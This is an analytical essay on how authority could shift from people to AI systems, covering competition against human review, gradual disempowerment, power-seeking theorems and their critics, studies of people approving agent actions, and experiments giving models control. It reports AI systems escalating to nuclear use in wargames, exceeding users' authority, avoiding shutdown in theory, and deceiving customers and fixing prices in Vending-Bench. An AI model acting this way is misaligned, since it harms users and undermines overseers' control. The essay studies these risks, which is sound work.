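The prospect of future losses could also lead both firms to keep review. If each keeps it only as long as the other does, a firm that drops it gains 3 once and loses 2 in every later year. Keeping review is then worthwhile for a firm that values each year's profit at 60% or more of the previous year's. But each firm must be able to tell whether the other is still reviewing properly, and from outside, routine sign-off looks the same as substantive review. For example, a firm could keep all its reviewers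 but give them only 72 seconds per decision.

The game also assumes that the firms bear the damage from their own mistakes. If the public bears most of it instead, both firms might earn 12 without review and would have no reason to want an agreement. Only outsiders would then have an interest in restoring review.

Countries have no common regulator that could fine them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the US would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". If every government reasons like this, a mistaken belief about a rival's weapons could be enough to start the shift to autonomous weapons.

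### Why more competition can make it worse

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, work out a similar trap for any number of firms. A firm that replaces a worker saves money, but the worker was also a customer, and the lost spending hurts every firm in the market. If there are *N* equal firms, each bears only 1/*N* of the loss it causes. The share of tasks a firm automates is

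*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

where *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* is the spending lost per task and *k* measures how quickly the remaining tasks become harder to automate. The share cannot go below zero or above one.

In one illustration, AI does a $100 task for $30, which saves the firm $70 but reduces spending by $35. With *k* at 100, a monopolist automates 35% of tasks, which is also the best rate for all firms together. Two competitors each automate 52.5%, and ten each automate 66.5%. The competing firms do this with perfect foresight, and their owners lose along with the workers.

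As AI gets cheaper, more markets fall into the trap. If AI cost $90 per task, the saving would be only $10, and firms would automate only in markets with at least four competitors. At $30, even a monopolist would automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that voluntary agreements would not hold, because each firm would gain by breaking them. Of the six remedies they compare, only a tax on automation, equal to the loss each firm ignores, removes the problem.

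Their model is about layoffs, so it applies to human review only where a firm that drops review damages something all firms share, such as public trust in automated services. They also cite Bastani and Cachon, who found that motivating people to oversee AI effectively becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. If a system errs once in 10,000 decisions, an employer has to pay for 10,000 careful checks to catch one mistake.

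### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from firms to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But people also get much of their protection without anyone intending it, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

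Companies pay people wages, and people determine what companies produce by spending them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, companies pay less in wages and have less reason to produce what people want. In the milder version, people may even grow richer through investments or state payments, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. In the severe version, AI operations outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford some necessities.

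Kulveit and colleagues name several pressures in this direction besides competition. Companies can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also face wage, safety and tax rules that hardly apply to AI. A third pressure is that people stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, and firms stop teaching them. Those skills could become scarce before AI can fully replace them, leaving few people able to take the work back.

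To show how much the economy has needed people, Kulveit and colleagues say that labour's share of US GDP has been "remarkably stable" at around 60% for over a century. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official US figures in which the share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. So the share is less stable than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, and it can drop nine points without people obviously losing control of the economy. The same study estimates that further automation would raise average wages even as labour's share fell. But in Kulveit and colleagues' own illustration, wages also rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete, so rising wages in the next few years would fit both accounts.

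Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. This limits how harmful a belief can become, but the limit could weaken now that AI systems can write, select and pass on material themselves. An early example, which did little harm, is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies easily fall into the same behaviour. Cultural influence of this kind probably affects authority most where people depend on AI systems for the news and analysis they would need to judge what AI systems do.

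States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that links this need to public education and wider political rights. They compare an AI-powered state to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can therefore ignore their citizens. A general strike seriously threatens a government that raises 80% of its revenue from people's work. If AI companies supplied 90% of the revenue and needed few workers, the same strike would barely affect the budget. The government would also need fewer police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

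Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it became rich from oil, and it kept them. The comparison with oil therefore does not show that democracy must decay when a state stops depending on its citizens. Dependence may matter more for creating political rights than for preserving them. But Norway still needs its people to staff the army, the courts and the civil service, and a highly automated state might not.

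A healthy part of society may be unable to correct a failing one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, for instance, would make people depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Companies could also spend their new wealth on influencing the rules, as the tobacco industry did for decades. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions tend to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. People would keep their votes and formal authority, but the real decisions would be made elsewhere.

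### Follow-ups and critics

Some of the work that followed in 2026 tries to make the idea more precise. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who takes advice from an AI system. It measures disempowerment as

*Dis*ₜ = *V*(alone) − E[*V*ₜ]

where *V*(alone) is what the person could have achieved at the start without the system, and E[*V*ₜ] is what they can expect to achieve by time *t*, judged by their original goals. Under the paper's assumptions, the outcome that people can guarantee while ignoring the advice gets worse as the system's influence over them grows, even if their goals never change.

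This index counts good advice in the person's favour, so it could conceal the problem. Suppose a planner who could score 60 unaided now scores 70 with advice. The index is −10, which looks like a gain. But if the planner's unaided score has meanwhile dropped to 40, giving up the adviser would lower the planner's score by 30 points instead of 10.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, cautions that deferring to an AI system disempowers people only if it distorts what they believe, value or do. Competition again links this to Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. If teams of people and AI produce work that departs from human values but is cheaper or better, they could displace people who work alone.

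In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario leaves out how societies behave, because it includes only feedback that makes matters worse and describes a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect to lose control to AI could organise, strike or elect governments that forbid it.

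This is a strong objection to gradual disempowerment as a forecast. To explain why people would not notice and stop the process, Kulveit and colleagues argue that each system puts pressure on the others, but this does not show that resistance would fail. The objection is weaker against the mechanism itself, because people's power to resist comes largely from being needed. A strike by grid engineers works only while the grid cannot run without them. Early resistance could easily succeed, but much of the danger is that people might not resist until they are less needed.

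Gradual disempowerment also lacks an agreed measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the concept still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised. Without a threshold for such figures, nobody can say how far the process has gone, and the claim is hard to refute.

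### Instrumental convergence and the power-seeking theorem

*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the chance that people will override an AI system as a disadvantage to that system, whatever its goal. It concludes that it could be rational for a single system, with no rivals and no harmful final goal, to manage the people who hold the veto. They would keep the right to refuse, but their refusals would no longer have much effect.

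Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) argued that very different goals call for some of the same means. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. For example, one AI system might aim to keep a grid stable and another to cut the grid's running costs. Both would do better with access to more substations and a larger budget, and neither could achieve anything after staff switched it off.

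Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. They asked which actions are best under most of the possible ways to assign rewards to states.

Suppose an agent has two possible actions. One leads to shutdown, and the other lets it choose among three other end states. The agent is rewarded only for the end state it reaches, and the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the second action is optimal three times in four. If that action kept 99 end states open instead of three, it would be optimal 99% of the time.

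The theorem applies to any set of rewards, not just random draws, because it considers every way of shuffling them among the states. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In 18 of them the 4 can be reached only through the second action, and in the other 6 it falls on shutdown. The four plans are equally likely to be best, but three of them start by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues show the same pattern in the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to one final screen and staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open.

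*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021) defines power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals, so keeping options open counts as seeking power. The paper conjectures, without proof, that optimal agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense, and it leaves open whether or when such agents would disempower others. Its theorems apply only to perfectly optimal agents in fully visible worlds with a finite number of states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many decision procedures that fall short of optimal, provided that changing a setting can redirect those procedures towards different outcomes.

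### Thorstad's and Gallow's critiques

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Warnings of catastrophe depend on the third claim, and the theorem supports at most the first two.

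Thorstad also objects to how the theorem counts states. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the alternative has three, the best state lies in Dreamland in ten cases out of thirteen. Either this change would make agents accept shutdown, in which case the problem is easy to fix, or a sensible agent would value all ten states about equally, in which case the number of states does not determine what the agent will do.

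Another criticism is that shuffling rewards does not show how a particular agent will behave. An agent built to value shutdown most will shut down, even if most shuffles of its rewards would have made it resist. Designers also do not choose rewards by shuffling, as Thorstad argues in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but add that rewards that avoid the problem may be hard to specify.

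Thorstad is less convincing on how well current models understand morality. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it gave good moral reasons for declining. A model's answer is only weak evidence of what it would do when given tools and a task to finish. Researchers have tested that behaviour more directly.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. It finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options but doubts that it leads to disempowering people, because disempowering them would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. The bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues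 that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

A modest version of the thesis survives these critiques. Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the thesis contains "at least an element of truth" but may predict little, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked. An AI system that plans many steps ahead can have a reason to keep its access and avoid interruption, but whether it acts on that reason depends on its other goals and its training.

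The modest version is enough for some transfers of authority. Many employees who would never rob a bank have borrowed a colleague's password to finish a job on time. The AI system that gave itself access to a neighbouring substation needed no more ambition than that. The bias against leaving things to chance that Gallow describes could also matter, because a system may treat a human reviewer's decision as a matter of chance.

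Competition could weaken the restraint that Thorstad relies on. An agent that stops to ask permission is slower than one that works around the need for it. If customers prefer the faster agent, developers have a reason to sell it, even though nobody set out to build a system that seeks power.

### Slow adoption and retained control

Both lines of argument assume that organisations will give AI systems a lot of work. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect this to take decades. They compare AI to electricity, which factories adopted slowly because they had to reorganise their work to benefit from it. In their view, AI research can advance quickly while useful products arrive more slowly and organisations change more slowly still, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think people can control very capable systems with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring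 and strict limits on access, and that much of human work will come to consist of such control.

Evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week by early 2026. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than 10% of people do. Asking a chatbot for advice is also very different from letting it run a power station, and California's grid operator still keeps AI in an advisory role. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that adoption will be slow for the most important decisions, even if they are wrong about general use.

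Slow adoption would help but would not remove the concern, because gradual disempowerment requires no sudden jump in capability. If AI systems took over another 2% of an institution's decisions each year, they would make half of them after 25 years. By then, many of the people who used to make those decisions would have retired. The institution could use those years to build good controls, or it could let its staff forget how to work without the system.

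The disagreement about control is largely about how much time and money it takes. In the two-firm game, a firm gains by dropping review because review is slow and expensive. If audits and access limits took so little time and money that a firm earned only 9 by dropping them while its rival kept them, each firm would do best to keep them as long as the other did. The firms would still need to trust each other, but they would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. Controls that check only the few most dangerous actions are more likely to meet this condition than review of everything.

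Customers and regulators can also punish carelessness. Uber suspended its road tests after the 2018 crash and sold its self-driving unit in 2020. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about industries where failures are visible and traceable. It is less reassuring where harm is rare, delayed or spread over many people.

### Whether power passes to the owners instead

Another objection is that power goes to the people who own AI systems, not to the systems themselves. If a company replaces 1,000 employees with software, its owners no longer have to negotiate with those employees. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related attraction for governments, since AI systems that remain under control do not take bribes, form rival factions or refuse orders on principle. The danger would come from a ruler with an automated police force, who would need the consent of fewer people than any previous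 ruler.

Like the point about vendors, this is probably right where owners understand what their systems do and can change it. It is also a serious danger in its own right. But Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems may work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee them. An owner would then be like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss.

Competition limits owners too. Once both firms in the game have dropped review, an owner who restores it alone earns 6 instead of 8. Owners in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model likewise automate more than they would collectively choose, and lose money as a result. They have formal authority over the decision, but any owner who chooses differently alone earns less. This gives owners a reason to leave an AI system's decisions in place, though it does not by itself put the system in charge.

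A practical test is whether the owner could change what the system does without serious damage to the business. If so, authority has passed from many people to a few. If the owner would have to shut down the business to do it, much of the effective authority has moved to the system, even though the owner still receives the profits. A small group could also take power from everyone else first and then find that it cannot manage without the systems it used.

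### Conditions that make a transfer likely

Together, the arguments suggest six conditions. None requires a hostile machine or a malicious person, and each is stronger in some settings than in others.

| Condition | How it moves authority | Where it is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap deployment | Automation pays for more tasks and in more markets | Work that needs new equipment or long safety approval |
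| Speed beyond human review | People approve what they have no time to check | Decisions that can wait, such as outages planned days ahead |
| Competition | Whoever keeps review loses business or military advantage | Monopolies, or industries where one rule binds every rival |
| Costly return to manual work | Nobody can afford to withdraw the system | Sites that keep trained staff and practise without AI |
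| Weak review | Formal approval hides the loss of real control | Reviewers with time, good records and the power to refuse |
| Power to extend permissions | The system can widen its own reach | Systems whose access only outsiders can change |

Not all of the conditions need to be present. A regional grid operator has no direct competitor, so it is under less pressure to drop review than a trading firm that loses money with every second of delay. But the grid operator would find it harder to stop depending on an AI system, because it cannot pause the electricity supply the way the firm can pause trading for an afternoon.

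Weakening one condition can also weaken others. Engineers who regularly run the grid by hand are better able to spot a bad recommendation. If managers know those engineers could take over tomorrow, they are freer to refuse a request from the system for another administrator account.

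## Experiments on people who approve AI actions

Many organisations try to control AI agents by requiring a person to approve their actions. That person keeps effective authority only if they refuse actions when they have good reason to. Researchers can test this by planting a harmful action among ordinary ones and counting how many people stop it.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers made by the company Anthropic, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, a separate AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large experiment behind the change.

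Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused.

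| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The 5% is based on just six refusals, but it suggests that an inattentive person will catch few of the commands that an automated check misses, because those commands are also harder for people to spot.

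Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If careless testers clicked faster, more of them would have reached a fiftieth prompt, which could explain part of the decline.

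Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since an agent that can work for hours without asking is more useful to customers. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for this interest to explain, but the company chose to test "clearly dangerous" commands, which suit an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

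The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a bad command could not have harmed them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that people relied too heavily on AI mainly in studies of paid online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their real work, so developers guarding their own company's database would probably refuse more than 13.6%. However, Anthropic reports that its real users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those prompts are likely harmless.

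Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless actions were blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a case close to this. When a stronger model ran Claude Code's check, it missed 1 of 24 unauthorised actions, compared with 10 for the usual model. It missed fewer because it gave no verdict on the harder cases, which Claude Code treats as a block. It also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, compared with 23 for the usual model. Anthropic reported earlier that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its own employees' work, so auto mode does not get its high score simply by blocking everything.

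### Too many prompts, or too little information

People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

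Part of the difference from 13.6% may come from the prompts, which explained each action in plain language. The session was also short, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers had to find one bad command among possibly dozens of harmless ones, which is closer to real work. Yan's out-of-bounds actions were milder, and some participants may have welcomed them. Of those asked to approve each action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

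Yan also tested whether fewer prompts would help. For a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to participants, including all seven that were out of bounds. This group blocked 53.9% of the out-of-bounds actions, no better than the group that answered all 18 prompts. Fatigue may matter less over 18 prompts than over 50, but removing harmless prompts does not by itself make people refuse harmful actions.

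Approval prompts often leave out what a reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises any code the script contains. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report and asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request itself doesn't reveal the problem.

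Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers twelve such requests each, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
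| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging it better added about eight points, which could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests, in a test where half of the requests were unsafe. The 33 seconds is less than the 72 seconds the overloaded grid controller has for each decision, but these tasks had at most 12 steps to check.

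### Automation bias

People may also approve an action because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's good advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national security task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then saw advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, an estimated 20% of people with the least background in AI changed their answer, compared with 25% of those with a moderate background and 16% of those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more willing to follow its advice, though some of those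 who switched were right to do so.

Military training might reduce the bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. In the easier trials where AI advice contradicted a person's first answer, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, while both groups rejected correct advice in about 45%. The cadets' advantage remained after an adjustment for skill at the task, but the comparison cannot show which part of their education produced it. The public also took the test three years before the cadets did.

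Participants in both experiments gave their own answer before they saw the advice. This may partly explain why they resisted wrong advice much more often than Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. An approval prompt shows people a finished proposal, so they may never form a view of their own.

In medicine, wrong advice can mislead even experienced specialists doing a task from their real work. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

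Training in AI is not a reliable protection either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Physicians whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%, while those with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

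Judges seem less inclined to defer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that judges in one trial followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and that other studies found frequent overrides. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, but the review also cites evidence that departures from the algorithm led to longer sentences for black defendants. Frequent overrides suggest that judges have kept effective authority, but do not show that they use it well.

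### What makes review more effective

The evidence best supports giving reviewers information that does not come from the system under review. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial of cardiologists who used AMIE, a medical AI system. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. They caught fabrications most of the time, and doctor and system together made fewer errors overall. In one case, AMIE described a heart abnormality that the scan report did not mention, a claim that a doctor could check against the report.

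Human review of an AI system's answers can get worse when the system chooses the supporting evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) showed 46 dermatology physicians an AI system's answers with citations. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When the system contradicted a physician's correct answer, the physician kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases if the citations seemed not to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if they seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged what the citations supported, so the link may not be causal.

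Other AI models can provide a second opinion. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians. Half saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and, beside each piece of its advice, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points).

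Clear signs of trouble also help people catch an AI's mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure, but when faulty code passed the available tests, they often missed the fault and remained confident. In earlier interviews, users told the same researchers that they checked less once the agent had done well, as Aghion and Tirole's theory of the rational boss predicts.

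It is unclear whether giving reviewers more time would help. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the best-informed reviewers took about twice as long as those given a short description, but they also had more to read, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time from that of information. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes the research on time pressure as inconclusive. The effort needed to correct a mistake may matter more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. The grid controller faces a similar obstacle, because they must give a reason for refusing an action but not for approving one.

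Evidence is mixed on whether asking people to make fewer decisions helps. Refusals fell over long sessions in Anthropic's study, but Yan found no benefit from cutting 18 prompts to ten. The type of decision may matter as much as the number, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. Broader approvals with firm limits can also reduce the number of prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. The paper's alternative restricts each such approval to a specific boundary, so a hasty click permits less.

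### The dilemma of automated approval

Auto mode would prevent more harm than Anthropic's testers did, but it hands another decision to a machine. One reply is that this gives up little effective human authority, because the testers' approval was already a formality. They would have let the agent proceed 86% of the time, even when its proposals were clearly dangerous.

This argument is persuasive when users click through prompts, but much less so when they read them. In its earlier account, Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews each action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. A company-wide default would also miss the same dangerous commands for every user, whereas careful users would each catch some of the ones they saw.

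Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points to the 11% it missed and asks for more independent confirmation. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This avoids part of the dilemma, because nobody has to approve an action the agent cannot take, but it also limits what the agent can do.

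Adding a person to an automated system may not make its decisions more accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial from the same year in which doctors working with AI did not automatically do better than AI alone. If adding people doesn't improve accuracy, the reasons to keep them involved include their ability to take back control later and their right to choose what the system is for.

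People also know things about their own wishes that an automated check has no access to. Yang and colleagues found that the automated checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved between 54% and 93% of actions that went beyond what the user was meant to have authorised. In one case, a user asked for old files to be deleted, and the check let the agent delete a colleague's files. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In the file-deletion case, a user who knew the files belonged to a colleague could have caught the mistake if the approval prompt had named the owner and the user had read it.

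Once Yang and colleagues wrote the limits into the requests, the checks missed only 8% to 26% of those actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. People could therefore keep authority over the limits while a machine enforces them.

It is unclear whether ordinary users would set such limits. Yang and colleagues took theirs from the benchmark's answer key, so they knew exactly what to forbid. Yan asked a third group of participants to write standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. These participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about.

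## Experiments on AI systems given power to act

When people approve nearly everything an AI agent proposes, the outcome depends mainly on what the agent chooses. Researchers study those choices by putting AI models in charge of an imaginary state, a budget or a software project and recording what they do.

### Simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave AI models command of eight invented nations for 14 turns. Each turn, a nation's model could choose among 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated to some degree, most of them even when the game began without a conflict. The nations entered arms races and, in rare cases, launched nuclear weapons.

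In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a tournament with three later models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led rival nuclear powers through a crisis, such as a contest over resources or a threat to a regime's survival. Every turn, each player announced an intention, which could be a bluff, and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to full nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

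In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 76% of games reached the threat of a strategic nuclear attack. Models reached full nuclear war three times, twice because the simulation's random accidents made GPT-5.2's chosen action more extreme. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The table gives shares of each model's games.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Made strategic threats | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
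|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0% | 75% |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline, but in only 17% of the games without one, where it never beat another model. A defence ministry that had tested it only in open-ended crises could have judged it too timid, or safely restrained, and failed to foresee how it would act in the last hours before an ultimatum expired. However, the comparison rests on only a few games, and Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

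The rules also rewarded escalation. Whichever side chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nobody died, and the score counted only territory. The 95% may therefore partly measure how well the models played to win. But the rules did not force them to escalate. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without either using a nuclear weapon. The tournament had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules.

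A game with no real stakes could overstate or understate how readily a model would escalate in a real crisis. Payne suggests that human restraint may rest partly on fear, which models may lack. If so, a model might escalate just as readily in a real crisis as in a game. But a model might also recognise that it is playing a game, and act more carefully when real lives are at risk. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences, but named the nations after colours, which makes the exercise fairly easy to recognise as a game.

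Instructions also make a large difference. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) made two simple, non-technical changes to the wargame from an earlier study and substantially reduced escalation. This is encouraging for an institution that writes its instructions carefully, but it also means that escalation rates from one wargame are weak evidence of how the same model would behave under different instructions.

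### Running a business

Trials with real money have real stakes, though smaller ones than a nuclear crisis. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work. The companies reported in *Project Vend* that the shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and let people talk it into discounts. Although it had formal authority over prices, much of the effective authority passed to customers who could persuade it to lower them.

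Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending machine business. Later models became much better at making money, and some became more ruthless. When Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, the model promised customers refunds that it did not pay and agreed on prices with rival sellers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at the "high" setting for computing effort, not at the maximum.

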